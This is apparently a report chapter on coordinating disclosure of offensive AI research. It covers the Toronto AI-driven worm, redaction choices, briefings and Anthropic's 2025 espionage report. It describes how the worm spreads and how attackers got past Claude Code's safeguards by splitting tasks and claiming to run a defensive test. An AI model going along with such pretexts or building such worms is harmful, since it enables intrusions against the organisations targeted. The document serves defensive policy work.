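AI companies can use the Frontier Model Forum to warn each other about a weakness that affects several of them. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Meserole, all six have signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models, which they do over a private channel. A researcher can report a finding to one member and ask it to alert the others, but sharing is voluntary, so that member may decline.

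Outsiders can see who belongs to the channel and what kinds of information it covers, but Meserole's testimony gives no figures on how many findings members had shared, how quickly they had shared them or how many fixes resulted. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much the channel is used. The number of findings shared and the time taken to fix each one would be enough to judge it, and publishing those figures would not reveal any jailbreaks.

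The reasoning-traces case shows how such a channel could fail. Green reported the weakness to OpenAI and Anthropic in May, and in July Google's models turned out to have the same kind of weakness. Outsiders can't tell whether either company had warned Google. Neither had much reason to, because one couldn't reproduce the problem and the other saw no security implications. Meserole wants channels like this to favour important signals over volume, which keeps them usable, but the first recipient may then not pass on a finding it underrates.

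Legal uncertainty may also discourage companies from sharing information. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what competitors can tell one another under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies give to the government voluntarily. The channel also leaves out SpaceXAI and Chinese developers such as Moonshot, which are not members.

Panfilov and colleagues avoided these gaps by contacting every affected provider themselves. Other researchers can do this by sending each company the full report on the same day, with a list of the other recipients and a proposed publication date. Those without contacts at a company can try the CERT Coordination Center, directly or through FLARE-AI.

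## Workshops and government briefings before publication

In a pre-publication briefing, researchers share results early with chosen outsiders, either individually or at a closed workshop. Even when no patch exists, this gives security firms time to work on detecting the attack, and hospitals and power companies time to check their own machines, before attackers read the paper.

The outsiders' power over the paper can vary widely. Researchers may only tell them the result, ask for advice they are free to ignore, or need their approval to publish. The sentence "we consulted the authorities before publication" fits all three cases, so a reader can't tell from it whether an official could have stopped the paper. An adviser who pays for the research can have nearly as much power as someone whose approval is required.

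### The Toronto worm

In 2026, a team at the University of Toronto briefed Canadian officials before publishing a study of an AI-driven worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. In 2017, the WannaCry worm infected more than 300,000 machines in 150 countries through one flaw in Windows, so one patch was enough to protect a machine.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues describe a prototype worm that works out a separate attack for each machine it reaches. Nicolas Papernot, a professor of computer engineering, supervised the work, and his co-authors included researchers at Cambridge and at the software company ServiceNow. The team wanted to know whether people were right to dismiss small open-weight models as too weak for serious attacks.

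The worm starts as an agent on one machine. It examines other machines on the network, chooses or writes an attack, and revises its plan if the attack fails. Once it has administrator control of a machine, it copies its code there and starts an independent copy of itself. It may also use passwords found on one machine to get into the next. The model needs a graphics processor, so infected machines that have one also run the model for copies on cameras, printers and other less powerful devices. Because the victims' machines supply the computing power, no AI company can cut off the worm's access to the model.

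The team ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated virtual network of 33 hosts. On average, it exploited 23.1 hosts and infected 20.4, or about 62% of the network. It used published flaws and common mistakes such as reused passwords, but no zero-days. It needed about five days to reach half the network because each target took hundreds of queries to the model.

The researchers had given the network common corporate weaknesses, and every host could reach every other, which they call a worst case. Dividing the network into sections would have slowed the worm considerably. They also gave the worm no means of hiding, so it left obvious traces, such as adding its own login keys to one host after another. Dan Lahav, chief executive of the testing firm Irregular, says there is usually a meaningful gap between laboratory results and real damage, and that clumsy AI behaviour can set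 off defences (*Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI*, The Star, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times).

Halstead and Righetti (2026) argue in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that the hardest part of building a worm like WannaCry is developing an exploit that works on widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control and needs no action by the user. The Toronto worm had no such exploit and took a slower route that depends on poorly maintained networks, so their estimate of billions of dollars in added yearly damage doesn't apply to it.

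### How the team prepared its release

Guan and colleagues found that research like theirs needed new institutional processes. They worked with the university's research and information security offices and now recommend that experts review the containment of such experiments separately from the science.

Papernot handled the discussions with the university and government about misuse and disclosure. Before publication, the team shared its findings with national science, security and defence bodies and asked how to publish without helping attackers. It then released a "significantly altered" manuscript that left out the model's name and other details.

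The team says it used these discussions to inform people and ask for advice. The researchers write that they themselves concluded that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks. According to U of T Engineering News' *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*, Papernot felt compelled to go public as early as possible so that people could protect themselves. The paper came out on 2 June.

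The paper's funding came from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, and from a Canadian research council grant in partnership with ServiceNow and Defence Research and Development Canada, the defence department's research agency. The paper states that the researchers don't represent the agency or the government.

The defence research agency may have been both a funding partner and one of the defence bodies that gave advice. Consulting such an agency about a new weapon is sensible, and nothing suggests that it interfered, but readers would need to know whether the grant agreement let either funding partner delay publication.

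In *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models* (Pinto, 2026), Papernot argues that universities can be a "transparency bridge" between companies, governments and the public. He says governments can rely on a university's findings without raising concerns about interference. His argument would be more convincing if the team published the relevant terms of the grant and the advice it received.

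### What the briefings changed

The manuscript changed before publication, but outsiders can't compare the drafts or tell whether a given change came from officials, the university or the authors. The lab's published answers and the university's announcement identify the government bodies only by type. They don't give the dates of the briefings or mention any warning an agency issued as a result. The briefings may have improved the paper without giving any hospital or company time to prepare.

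The results are also hard to check. The team withheld the model's name and parts of the harness, so nobody can rebuild the worm from the paper and rerun the test. The team plans to let vetted researchers apply for access to the code.

In the meantime, journalists had few people to ask. The only outside expert quoted in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* is David Lie, who was not on the team but works at the same university. The Star also quotes him and describes him as having reviewed the paper, and Guan and colleagues thank him for his feedback. His opinion is informed but not fully independent.

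A briefing can help with this problem. The team could have shown the full records to an expert at another institution, who could then have said publicly whether the withheld details supported the results. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and public health expert, reviewed Anthropic's findings before their release, so she could comment on them under her own name. A reviewer of the worm would also have needed the logs, because the manuscript alone can't confirm that the worm infected 20 machines.

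It isn't clear that a longer delay would have achieved much. In October, Anthropic warned that small models might be months away from copying themselves onto home devices. In *Hackers’ new weapon could soon hide in your smart home* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), Papernot said the new part was splitting a model across several cheap devices. So other researchers published closely related work within about four months. But Anthropic's researchers may have learned from the Toronto paper, so the interval doesn't show how long the idea would otherwise have stayed out of public view.

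### Few papers report a briefing

Briefings before publication seem to be rare in research on offensive AI, or at least rarely reported, and well-documented examples of invited workshops are even harder to find. Happe and Cito audited 54 papers on attacking agents and found that 57% acknowledged that others could misuse the work, but only 15% reported a concrete step against misuse. Three papers described contacting a model's developer about dangerous capabilities. Happe and Cito did not count workshops or government briefings, and some authors may have held one without mentioning it.

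Conference rules give authors little reason to hold a workshop or briefing before publication. Where the rules that Happe and Cito compared call for coordinated disclosure, they mean disclosure of vulnerabilities. Authors who found no new flaw can satisfy that requirement without warning anyone about what their agent can do. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), for example, reports private disclosure of the real flaws in its nonpublic test collection. That disclosure protects users of the affected software but doesn't give anyone advance notice of the study's results about AI.

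Many papers don't need a briefing. If a new agent does slightly better than last month's on a public benchmark, defenders would learn nothing from a closed meeting that they couldn't learn from the preprint.

### Two cases from chemistry and biology

The first of these cases began when the Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak at a conference on technologies that might affect the chemical and biological weapons treaties. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is a small American company that uses a generative AI model to propose new drugs.

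*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company's researchers had never seriously considered such misuse before the invitation. Their software normally penalised molecules it predicted to be toxic. To prepare for the conference, they made it reward toxicity instead and steered it towards compounds like the nerve agent VX. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including VX and several other known chemical weapons.

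The researchers did not make any of the molecules or check whether anyone could. The experiment therefore showed how quickly software can propose candidates, which are still far from usable weapons. Two of the four authors, a biosecurity scholar and an arms-control specialist at the Spiez Laboratory, came from outside the company and gave the paper expert advice from the start. But a meeting intended to reduce a danger had prompted someone to produce a list of possible poisons. Organisers who ask researchers to imagine misuse should agree with them beforehand which experiments not to run.

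In the second case, a briefing led to repairs. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to spot requests for dangerous genes. A team led by Microsoft used freely available AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*). The team generated more than 70,000 variants with different sequences that might still work like the originals, and the screening tools missed many of them.

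Before publishing in *Science*, the team alerted DNA suppliers and the developers of the screening tools, and worked with them on patches. Several of these specialists became co-authors. After the updates, the tools caught on average about 97% of the variants that the team judged most likely to work. The team worked entirely on computers, so it couldn't determine how many of the variants that still got through would be harmful.

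The suppliers could act on the warning because almost anyone who wants to turn a designed sequence into a protein needs DNA, which a limited number of companies sell. No similar group of companies is in a position to keep an AI worm from reaching its victims. The nearest equivalents are the makers of operating systems and of the security software that runs on millions of machines. They could have used the traces the Toronto worm left to write detection rules, though a worm built to hide would leave fewer.

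### Government review of cryptography and flu papers

Researchers who brief a government may worry that it will try to block publication. American cryptographers faced this risk in the late 1970s, when universities began to publish research in a field previously confined largely to the National Security Agency (NSA). In 1978, the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but withdrew the order after protests.

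The American Council on Education, an association of universities, then convened a study group that included Davida and the NSA's general counsel. The group first met in 1980. In February 1981, it recommended a voluntary trial in which authors would send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes or a delay, an advisory committee would consider disputes, and authors could refuse.

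Davida dissented, arguing that restraints would weaken civilian research and leave the data of businesses and citizens less well protected. He said the NSA should do its job by staying ahead of others. He was right about the value of the research, since published cryptography now protects payments and private messages around the world. But authors could and did ignore the voluntary scheme, so this doesn't show that it did much harm.

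A later case shows that a government request can have the same effect as an order. In 1989, Xerox sent the NSA a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. The agency asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But a reviewer gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

The best-known review of biology research before publication came too late to be private. In 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. Both had submitted papers, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference, before an American advisory board examined the work. In December, the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments.

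The board could only advise, but the US government had funded both projects, and the journals delayed publication. In February 2012, experts convened by the World Health Organization favoured publishing in full after a delay. They doubted that anyone could quickly set up a system to share the withheld details only with those who needed them. In March, after seeing revised manuscripts and hearing more from the researchers, the American board supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The papers appeared in May and June.

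One reason for the reversal was clearer information about the danger. Fouchier explained, for instance, that ferrets infected through the air had not died. If the researchers and the board had discussed this before the papers went to the journals, they might have avoided part of the delay.

Fouchier also needed a licence from the Dutch government, which treated sending the manuscript abroad as an export. He applied under protest and received the licence in April. Similar rules could affect offensive AI research. Happe and colleagues note that the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, and a European Union regulation both list intrusion software as a controlled dual-use item. Later amendments to the Wassenaar rules exempted vulnerability disclosure, but the exemption may not cover giving foreign experts a working attack tool. A team should consult its university's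 export control office before it invites anyone from abroad.

### Planning a briefing

The research team should first invite people who can protect many others. For a study like Toronto's, these would include the national cyber agency, a few makers of operating systems and security software, and organisations that can pass advice to hospitals and utilities. The team should also invite someone who doubts the result, because people who already accept it are unlikely to ask whether the worm would survive outside the laboratory. The model's developer should come too, since it can test its next model for the same ability.

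Choosing a government agency to brief is harder. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security both defend networks, but each is part of its country's signals intelligence agency, which may have its own uses for the attack. Researchers can't rely on either centre to keep the information from the rest of its agency, so they should share only what they would be willing to give an intelligence service.

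Most guests should see the results, the test conditions and the traces that defenders could look for. The research team can keep the code, the prompts and the full harness to itself. One or two independent experts should see more, on the team's own machines and without taking copies, so that they can vouch for the findings.

No standard prescribes how long all this should take. A team could work to the following timetable:

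| Time before publication | What happens |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks | The university's security and export control staff agree what the team may show, and the authors set a publication date |
| Six weeks | The national cyber agency receives a two-page summary and suggests other guests |
| Five weeks | About a dozen people attend a half-day closed workshop |
| Four weeks | Guests send their comments in writing |
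| Last three weeks | The authors revise the paper while defenders write detection rules and advice |
| Publication | The paper lists who saw it early, what they asked for and what the authors changed |

There is little evidence on how much time defenders need. In Halstead and Righetti's survey of about 20 experts, the median respondent thought that a four-month head start for defenders would reduce the risk from worms, though several doubted that four months would be enough. But the question was about early access to a powerful model, which defenders could use to find and fix flaws. A briefing gives them only information, so the same head start would probably help them less.

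Guests should agree to keep the results confidential until the publication date, but should be allowed to warn colleagues who need to act. A single recipient can leak the results, as happened in the Merkle case, so the team should have a version ready to publish at short notice. Defenders then won't have to rely on rumours.

A closed meeting also gives its guests an advantage. A security company could advertise protection against a threat its competitors haven't heard of, and a briefing held only in Canada doesn't help a hospital in Kenya. The team can require companies that attend to share their detection rules publicly on publication day. It can also ask the national agency to warn its foreign counterparts, though the agency may warn only allies.

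Authors can resist pressure most easily if the terms are in writing before anyone sees the results. Under those terms, guests may comment but not veto, and may request one extension of up to 30 days if they give a specific reason, such as an unreported flaw that the paper would reveal. An official who claims a legal power to stop publication should name the law, and the university's lawyers, not the researchers, should reply. These protections matter most for junior authors. At least two of the worm paper's four lead authors were doctoral students, who have more to lose than a professor if another group publishes first.

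Before sending invitations, the team should ask the national agency what it would do with the extra weeks. If neither the agency nor the team can name anyone who would use the extra time, the team should skip the workshop and publish.

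## Choosing what to publish and what to withhold

With or without a briefing, a team has to decide what to publish and what to withhold. Publishing everything lets other researchers check the result but also lets attackers reuse the work, while publishing only the conclusion forces readers to take it on trust. Most teams choose something in between, and the choice is easier once they separate their findings from what they built to get them.

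### Who gains from publication

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe set out a way to estimate whether a publication would help attackers more than defenders. They wrote it at Oxford after the staged release of GPT-2, when both OpenAI and its critics were borrowing arguments from software security.

To judge how much a paper would help attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by working it out or hearing it from one another, and whether they could use it. A paper helps attackers most when they are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it.

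How much defenders gain from publication depends on the same two questions, and also on how many people would work on a fix, whether a good one exists and how easily it can spread. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys and change the locks by hand in each building. Publication therefore helped defenders much less than disclosing a software flaw would, because an update can repair software everywhere within days.

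Researchers often justify publishing by arguing that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude this argument, because if every group reasoned that way, every group would publish. They suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. For the same reason, they set aside the argument that a paper adds little to what others have already published.

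Here is the framework applied to two findings:

| Question | A flaw in a web browser | A worm that runs on a small open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get it anyway? | Yes, some could find the same flaw with the same AI model | They could think of the idea, but a working version takes expert effort |
| Could they use it? | At once, if the paper includes an exploit | Few could rebuild it from a description, but many could run the code |
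| Is there a fix? | Yes, often within weeks | Partly: patches, separate passwords, divided networks |
| How does the fix spread? | Through automatic updates | Each organisation has to do the work itself |

For the browser flaw, the answers support a short delay and then publishing full details. For the worm, they support publishing that it works but withholding the code. Splitting a result this way makes sense because, as Shevlane and Dafoe explain, a scientific insight mainly helps capable attackers who had nearly found it themselves, whereas finished code helps people who could never have written it.

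Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, which are on average harder to change than software. That reason applies only partly to offensive research, which mostly concerns attacks on computers. It applies more to the worm than to the browser flaw, because the worm exploited habits such as reusing passwords.

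The framework does not weight its factors, so two careful people could fill in the same table and reach different decisions. It also leaves out every benefit of publishing other than security, such as letting the public see what laboratories are doing.

### When a delay pays

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team has written a paper describing a new attack technique. Once the paper is public, attackers use the technique for 100 break-ins a month. Defenders need two months to respond, after which the number falls to 40 a month. If the team publishes today, attackers will use the technique for 2 × 100 + 10 × 40 = 600 break-ins in the first year.

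If the team waits two months instead, the total depends on how many break-ins the technique already causes and on whether the team briefs defenders during the wait so that their defences are ready on publication day.

| Break-ins a month before publication | Year's total if defenders are briefed | Year's total if nobody is briefed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 + 400 = 420 | 20 + 200 + 320 = 540 |
| 80 | 160 + 400 = 560 | 160 + 200 + 320 = 680 |

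The delay prevents the most break-ins, 180, when few attackers know the technique and defenders use the time. When attackers already know the technique and defenders don't, the delay adds 80 break-ins, because it only keeps defenders uninformed for two more months.

The same numbers that seem to support waiting without telling anyone, including the total of 540 break-ins, also support never publishing. Waiting helps in this example only because publication permanently raises break-ins from 10 a month to 40. If the team stayed silent all year, there would be 120.

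That argument fails if attackers discover the technique themselves. If they did so after three months and defenders remained unaware, silence would lead to 3 × 10 + 9 × 100 = 930 break-ins. The team's most important estimate is therefore how soon attackers would discover the technique without help. It could be soon, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

### What a team can hold back

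A paper on offensive AI has several parts that a team can publish or withhold separately.

| Part | Whom withholding it hinders | What people checking the result lose |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Attackers who could run it but not write it | The ability to rerun the experiment and find errors in it |
| Harness design | Skilled attackers building their own | A way to tell how much the tools contributed |
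| Model name and version | Few people, if the description fits only a few models | The ability to test the same model in another harness |
| Prompts | Attackers who don't know how to instruct or jailbreak the model | Knowledge of what hints the model received |
| Transcripts | Attackers who want worked examples | Evidence that the model did what the paper reports |
| Targets | Attackers looking for unpatched software | A way to judge how hard or realistic the test was |

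Which parts to publish depends on the study. Lee and Brumley could release the code of ExploitBench because the flaws it covers were old and had been repaired. Transcripts need the most care, since a single one may contain a working exploit, a stolen password and the only proof that the model exploited the intended flaw.

A team that withholds files can still publish a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Someone who gets access later can then confirm that these are the files the team had when it published.

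### The Toronto redactions

Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto had to make most of these choices for their AI-driven worm, and they explain them before the introduction of their preprint. They describe the worm's eight phases, its three levels of memory and five of the steps in its reasoning loop. They also list the flaws on the test machines and the worm's success rates. They leave out the other reasoning steps, most of the tools and many details of how they got the worm to work reliably. For each omission, they considered whether it would prevent other researchers from understanding the threat.

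The researchers also decided not to build some things. They gave the worm no means of concealment, because they could demonstrate the threat without it. Not building a capability is the safest way to withhold it, since nobody can leak or steal code that doesn't exist.

Withholding the harness was well justified, because a published harness becomes more dangerous whenever someone plugs in a better model, and its makers can't prevent this. Happe and colleagues cite Cochise, a penetration-testing harness two of them built, whose success rate rose 16- to 25-fold with the models released around November 2025. The worm would probably improve too, since about two-thirds of its failed exploits came from mistakes such as faulty code, which a stronger model would make less often.

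The case for withholding the model's name is much weaker. Guan and colleagues describe an unmodified open-weight model, published in 2025, that fits on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. An attacker could use that description to shortlist models but would still lack the harness.

By contrast, Happe and colleagues advise researchers who build offensive tools to test at least two models and name the exact versions. Readers can then tell how much of the result came from the model and how much from the harness.

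Guan and colleagues, the Toronto team, conclude that the design of the harness, more than the ability of the model, limits what such agents can do. But they ran the worm on only one model, and that model's many coding errors suggest that it was a limit as well. If they had named the model, another group could have run it in a plain harness to see how much it could do on its own. Security firms could also have looked for the model's files on machines where they didn't belong, at least until attackers switched models.

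The team could have named the model at little risk, or repeated part of the experiment with a second model and named that one. Happe and colleagues recommend controlled access to the attacking components when research improves both attack and defence, and they do not ask for the rest of the worm to be public.

### Vetted access

Only the research team can currently use the worm's code, settings and experimental data. Guan and colleagues are working with the university on a process for qualified researchers to request access for defensive research, subject to vetting and a usage agreement. The preprint does not give the approval criteria or specify who will decide.

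Those details will determine whether other researchers can really check the work. The team has a stake in who examines its work, so someone outside the team should decide on applications. The usage agreement should let approved researchers publish results that contradict the original. Each copy that leaves the university could also be stolen, so approved researchers should run their experiments on the team's own machines where possible.

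Guan and colleagues also plan to release their test environment when the paper is formally published, along with a description of how they contained the worm. The environment could help others verify the results more than access to the code would, because another group could build its own agent around a named model and release it on the same 33 machines. If that agent spread about as well, the main finding would hold without anyone having seen the original worm. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the new harness might be worse than the original.

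The Toronto team wants the field to agree on rules for redaction that draw on reviews of dangerous biology research and on coordinated disclosure. Until it does, each team will set its own rules, and readers will find it hard to tell whether an omission was necessary or just convenient for the team.

### What other papers do

Happe and Cito's audit of research on attacking agents shows how unusual the Toronto team's explanation is. The audit has changed a good deal between versions. The first, *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025), covers 16 papers describing 15 prototypes. Happe and Cito began with recent surveys, traced the references back to two early tools, one of them their own, and added later papers that cited either. They then read all the papers separately, compared the themes they noticed and reread everything against a common list.

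Thirteen of the 15 prototypes came with some mention of ethics, and ten with public code or other materials. One paper that worried Happe and Cito describes Incalmo, an attack toolkit from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic. The Incalmo team reported strong results on its simulated networks, but argued in its ethics section that the toolkit could do only limited harm because it had just five exploits. Readers can't reliably estimate the risk when a paper presents its tool as powerful in the results and weak in the ethics section.

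The latest version, from the summer of 2026, covers 54 papers, 35 of them formally published and 19 only preprints. Happe and Cito scored each paper on 11 points, including whether its authors discussed misuse, released code or reported bypassed safeguards. As a check, they had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol score the papers with the same codebook, and reviewed every disagreement themselves.

At least 21 of the papers (39%) had public source code. Nine (17%) described bypassing a model's safeguards, and none of those mentioned telling the developer. In 31 papers, the authors recognised the risk of misuse, but only seven of those papers described a concrete measure against it. Another nine offered general advice, such as keeping systems up to date, and the remaining 15 offered nothing. Researchers were much more careful to contain their own experiments, with 91% of all the papers describing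 some protection for the laboratory where the tests took place.

Half of the papers came with neither code nor prompts, but only about four of those 27 gave security as the reason. The other teams may have had unfinished code or commercial plans, so missing code alone doesn't show that a team was trying to protect the public.

People who cite the audit should say which version they mean, because the first version's figure of 87% for papers that mention ethics has no exact match in the latest one. The closest figure is 68%, which counts papers that discuss ethics either in a separate section or elsewhere. The latest version uses a larger sample that was chosen differently, so the drop doesn't show that researchers became less careful.

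Happe and Cito also changed their advice. In 2025 they left the decision on release to each author but leaned towards openness, arguing that authors could release general-purpose AI attack tools just as security professionals release conventional ones. In 2026 they asked conferences to require concrete measures against misuse, and they counted the public prototypes among the tools available to attackers.

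The audit covers only what authors wrote down, and Happe and Cito build such agents themselves and have their own papers in the sample. But a few unreported precautions would not close the gap between 31 papers and seven.

### What conferences demand

Conference rules could narrow that gap, but some of them are in tension with each other. USENIX Security, one of the main conferences in the field, required separate appendices on ethics and open science for its 2026 edition.

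In the ethics appendix, authors had to analyse whom their work might affect and how. According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, authors should list the harms they have reduced and those they haven't, then explain why they did the research and, separately, why they decided to publish it. The separation is useful because a justified experiment can still produce details that shouldn't be published.

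In the open-science appendix, authors had to list the artifacts (code, data and other materials) reviewers would need to evaluate the paper. They had to make these available at submission, but could withhold an artifact to stop attackers from using it "before defenses are deployed", if they explained why.

USENIX Security let authors withhold material only if the reviewers accepted their explanation. Otherwise, the authors had to share the material or lose the paper. Under the conference's *Ethics and open science policy*, this could happen even after reviewers had conditionally accepted the paper. USENIX's call for artifacts mentions zero-day exploits as something authors might have good reason to keep private. Even with a good reason, authors had to publish everything that wasn't sensitive. For the rest, USENIX recommended services such as Zenodo, which can store files permanently while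 the authors decide who may open them.

The two sets of rules conflict when withholding the code is the best way to reduce harm. The 2026 exception resolves this for an ordinary software flaw, since somebody will eventually deploy a defence. It is less clear how the exception applies to the Toronto worm, because no single defence exists and there is no date after which the code would be safe to release.

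In its preliminary call for the 2027 conference, USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason not to publish an artifact. The wording doesn't mention future defences, so it suits capability findings better. But USENIX also made the ethics appendix optional, though it strongly encourages one, and kept the open-science appendix mandatory.

As a result, a team must justify in writing a decision to withhold an attack tool, but not a decision to release one. Reviewers will still consider ethics, and can ask for more information or reject the paper. Even so, the written requirement applies to the wrong decision, because a team can release withheld code later but can't take back code it has released.

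Happe and Cito doubt that mandatory ethics sections would have changed much, since authors can satisfy most such rules by describing possible harms without reducing them. Under a better rule, every team with an offensive tool would state what it is releasing, what it is withholding and who could misuse each part.

USENIX also asks authors to show reviewers even the artifacts they won't publish, if at all possible. Its examples of acceptable reasons to refuse are confidentiality agreements and legal constraints, and don't include danger. Reviewers must keep the material confidential, and authors provide it through anonymous links that stay active throughout the review. Such a link is reasonable for a scoring script, but not for a working worm. Researchers with a study like Toronto's could instead offer the test environment, edited logs and a recording of one run, and ask the conference chairs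 beforehand whether that would be enough.

None of this controls when a paper first becomes public. USENIX lets authors post preprints during peer review, which is when the Toronto paper came out. Authors can ask USENIX to hold accepted papers until the conference opens on 11 August 2027, but that date is unrelated to when a fix will be ready.

### A partial release

A team can publish a lot even when its targets must stay secret. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026), by Tobias Heldt and three colleagues, compares how well AI systems attack software and how well they repair it. Part of the study used five private test environments. Four involved flaws the team had investigated, some of them still unpatched, and the fifth was a variant of a protocol that the team had constructed.

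Heldt and his colleagues named the models and gave the exact harness versions. They released anonymised results and the scripts that turn those results into the paper's tables. They withheld the targets, exploit instructions, patches, transcripts and detailed scoring rules. The paper identifies environments only by labels such as ENV-A, and types of flaw only by group number.

The Toronto team did almost the reverse, naming the flaws but withholding the model and most of the harness. Both teams' choices follow from what was already public. The Toronto team used known flaws and a new harness, while Heldt's team ran widely available harnesses on flaws that attackers might not have found.

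Readers can use the released files to confirm that repair scores were higher than attack scores in two of the private environments and lower in the other three. But they can't check whether the scores were fair, because the researchers wrote the grading programs and kept the details private.

In 117 rounds of the study, an AI defender changed a program's code and an AI attacker then tried to break in. The attacker won 115 of them, but it also won if the defender's repair had stopped the program from working. The team reviewed only five rounds in detail to see whether the repair had held, so the result doesn't establish that attackers got past 115 working repairs. Outsiders with the transcripts and patches could review more of the rounds.

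Heldt and his colleagues give two reasons for withholding the private files. The first is the danger to people who use the unpatched software, which will fade once maintainers fix the flaws and users install the updates. The second, which will remain after the flaws are patched, is that future models could learn published solutions during training or look them up during a test, making the tests useless as a measure of skill. The team offers controlled access and promises to help other researchers reproduce the work in full, though hosted models may have changed by the time they try.

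The team could also publish one of the five environments in full, including the grading program and every transcript, once maintainers had repaired its flaw and users had updated. Future models might learn the answers to that test, but readers could check how the team had scored the results, and the other four environments would remain private.

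## When the AI company itself makes the discovery

A developer that discovers a dangerous use of its own model can change the model or close accounts the same day, without persuading anyone else. But it also sells the model, and it holds the logs and unreleased models that outsiders would need to check what it reports. Anthropic was in this position several times between September 2025 and December 2026, most recently alongside OpenAI.

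### The spying campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, attributes the activity with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

The group's operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They built a harness that used Claude Code to carry out the attacks. To get past the model's safeguards, they split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was running a defensive test for a security firm. Claude then mapped the targets' systems, wrote exploits, collected passwords, and copied and sorted private data. A small number of the attacks succeeded.

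Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work and that people had made perhaps four to six critical decisions per attack. Anthropic didn't explain in the announcement how it measured that share. If it counted commands, a conventional scanning program would also get a high percentage, because it sends thousands of probes after one person starts it. The people chose the targets and built the harness, which may have been the hardest parts.

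Anthropic did report failures that made its model look less capable. Claude sometimes invented passwords, or claimed to have extracted secret information that was in fact public. The day after publication, Anthropic also corrected its claim that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The true rate was often just "multiple per second", so the first figure was hundreds of times too high. Only someone with access to Anthropic's logs could have supplied the right one.

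During the ten days Anthropic spent mapping the campaign, it banned accounts, worked with authorities and notified affected organisations "as appropriate". The public learned of the campaign about two months after the first signs of it. Anthropic was right to tell the authorities and affected organisations first, though it is unclear from "as appropriate" how many of the 30 targets it warned.

Many security professionals were unimpressed by the report. The Stack collected their complaints, most of which were about the lack of indicators of compromise. These are traces such as internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints, which a security team can look for in its own records. A consultant who goes by Kostas T called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Another specialist, djnn, pointed out that readers could verify very little of it and would not learn which tools the attackers had used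 or who was at risk.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and accused Anthropic of scaring people so that regulators would get rid of open-source models. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta competed with Anthropic and had released open-weight models. Outsiders can't establish Anthropic's motives, but they can check whether a report contains indicators. Other companies had included such details. In October 2025, the security firm Volexity published indicators for a different group that it believed was using AI, and OpenAI matched attackers' behaviour to a standard catalogue of techniques.

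Indicators such as addresses would mainly have helped organisations that Anthropic didn't know about. Anthropic could see only what the group did through Claude, so if the same people had attacked a 31st company with other tools, that company would have needed the indicators to find out. A continuing investigation can justify withholding some indicators for a while, but the company should then say that it is withholding them.

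### Whether the 2026 threat report answers the critics

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, is much more specific. It names attackers' malware, aliases and one of their domains, and has sections for indicators of compromise, including the attackers' internet addresses. It links one Russian espionage operation to Midnight Blizzard, a group known from public reporting. The group infected people through hotel Wi-Fi, a method Microsoft had described in July. Readers can therefore compare Anthropic's account with that of Microsoft, which saw the attacks from a different position.

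This answers the main complaint for the new cases, but it doesn't help anyone check the 2025 campaign, because the report covers only operations that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards.

The Russian case also suggests that published indicators are becoming less useful. The group had AI agents test its malware against security products and, if it was detected, rebuild it until it no longer was. A file fingerprint published months later would probably match nothing. Anthropic says that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". If it did so within days, that may have protected more people than the public report did. The report would be more useful if it gave the date of each notice.

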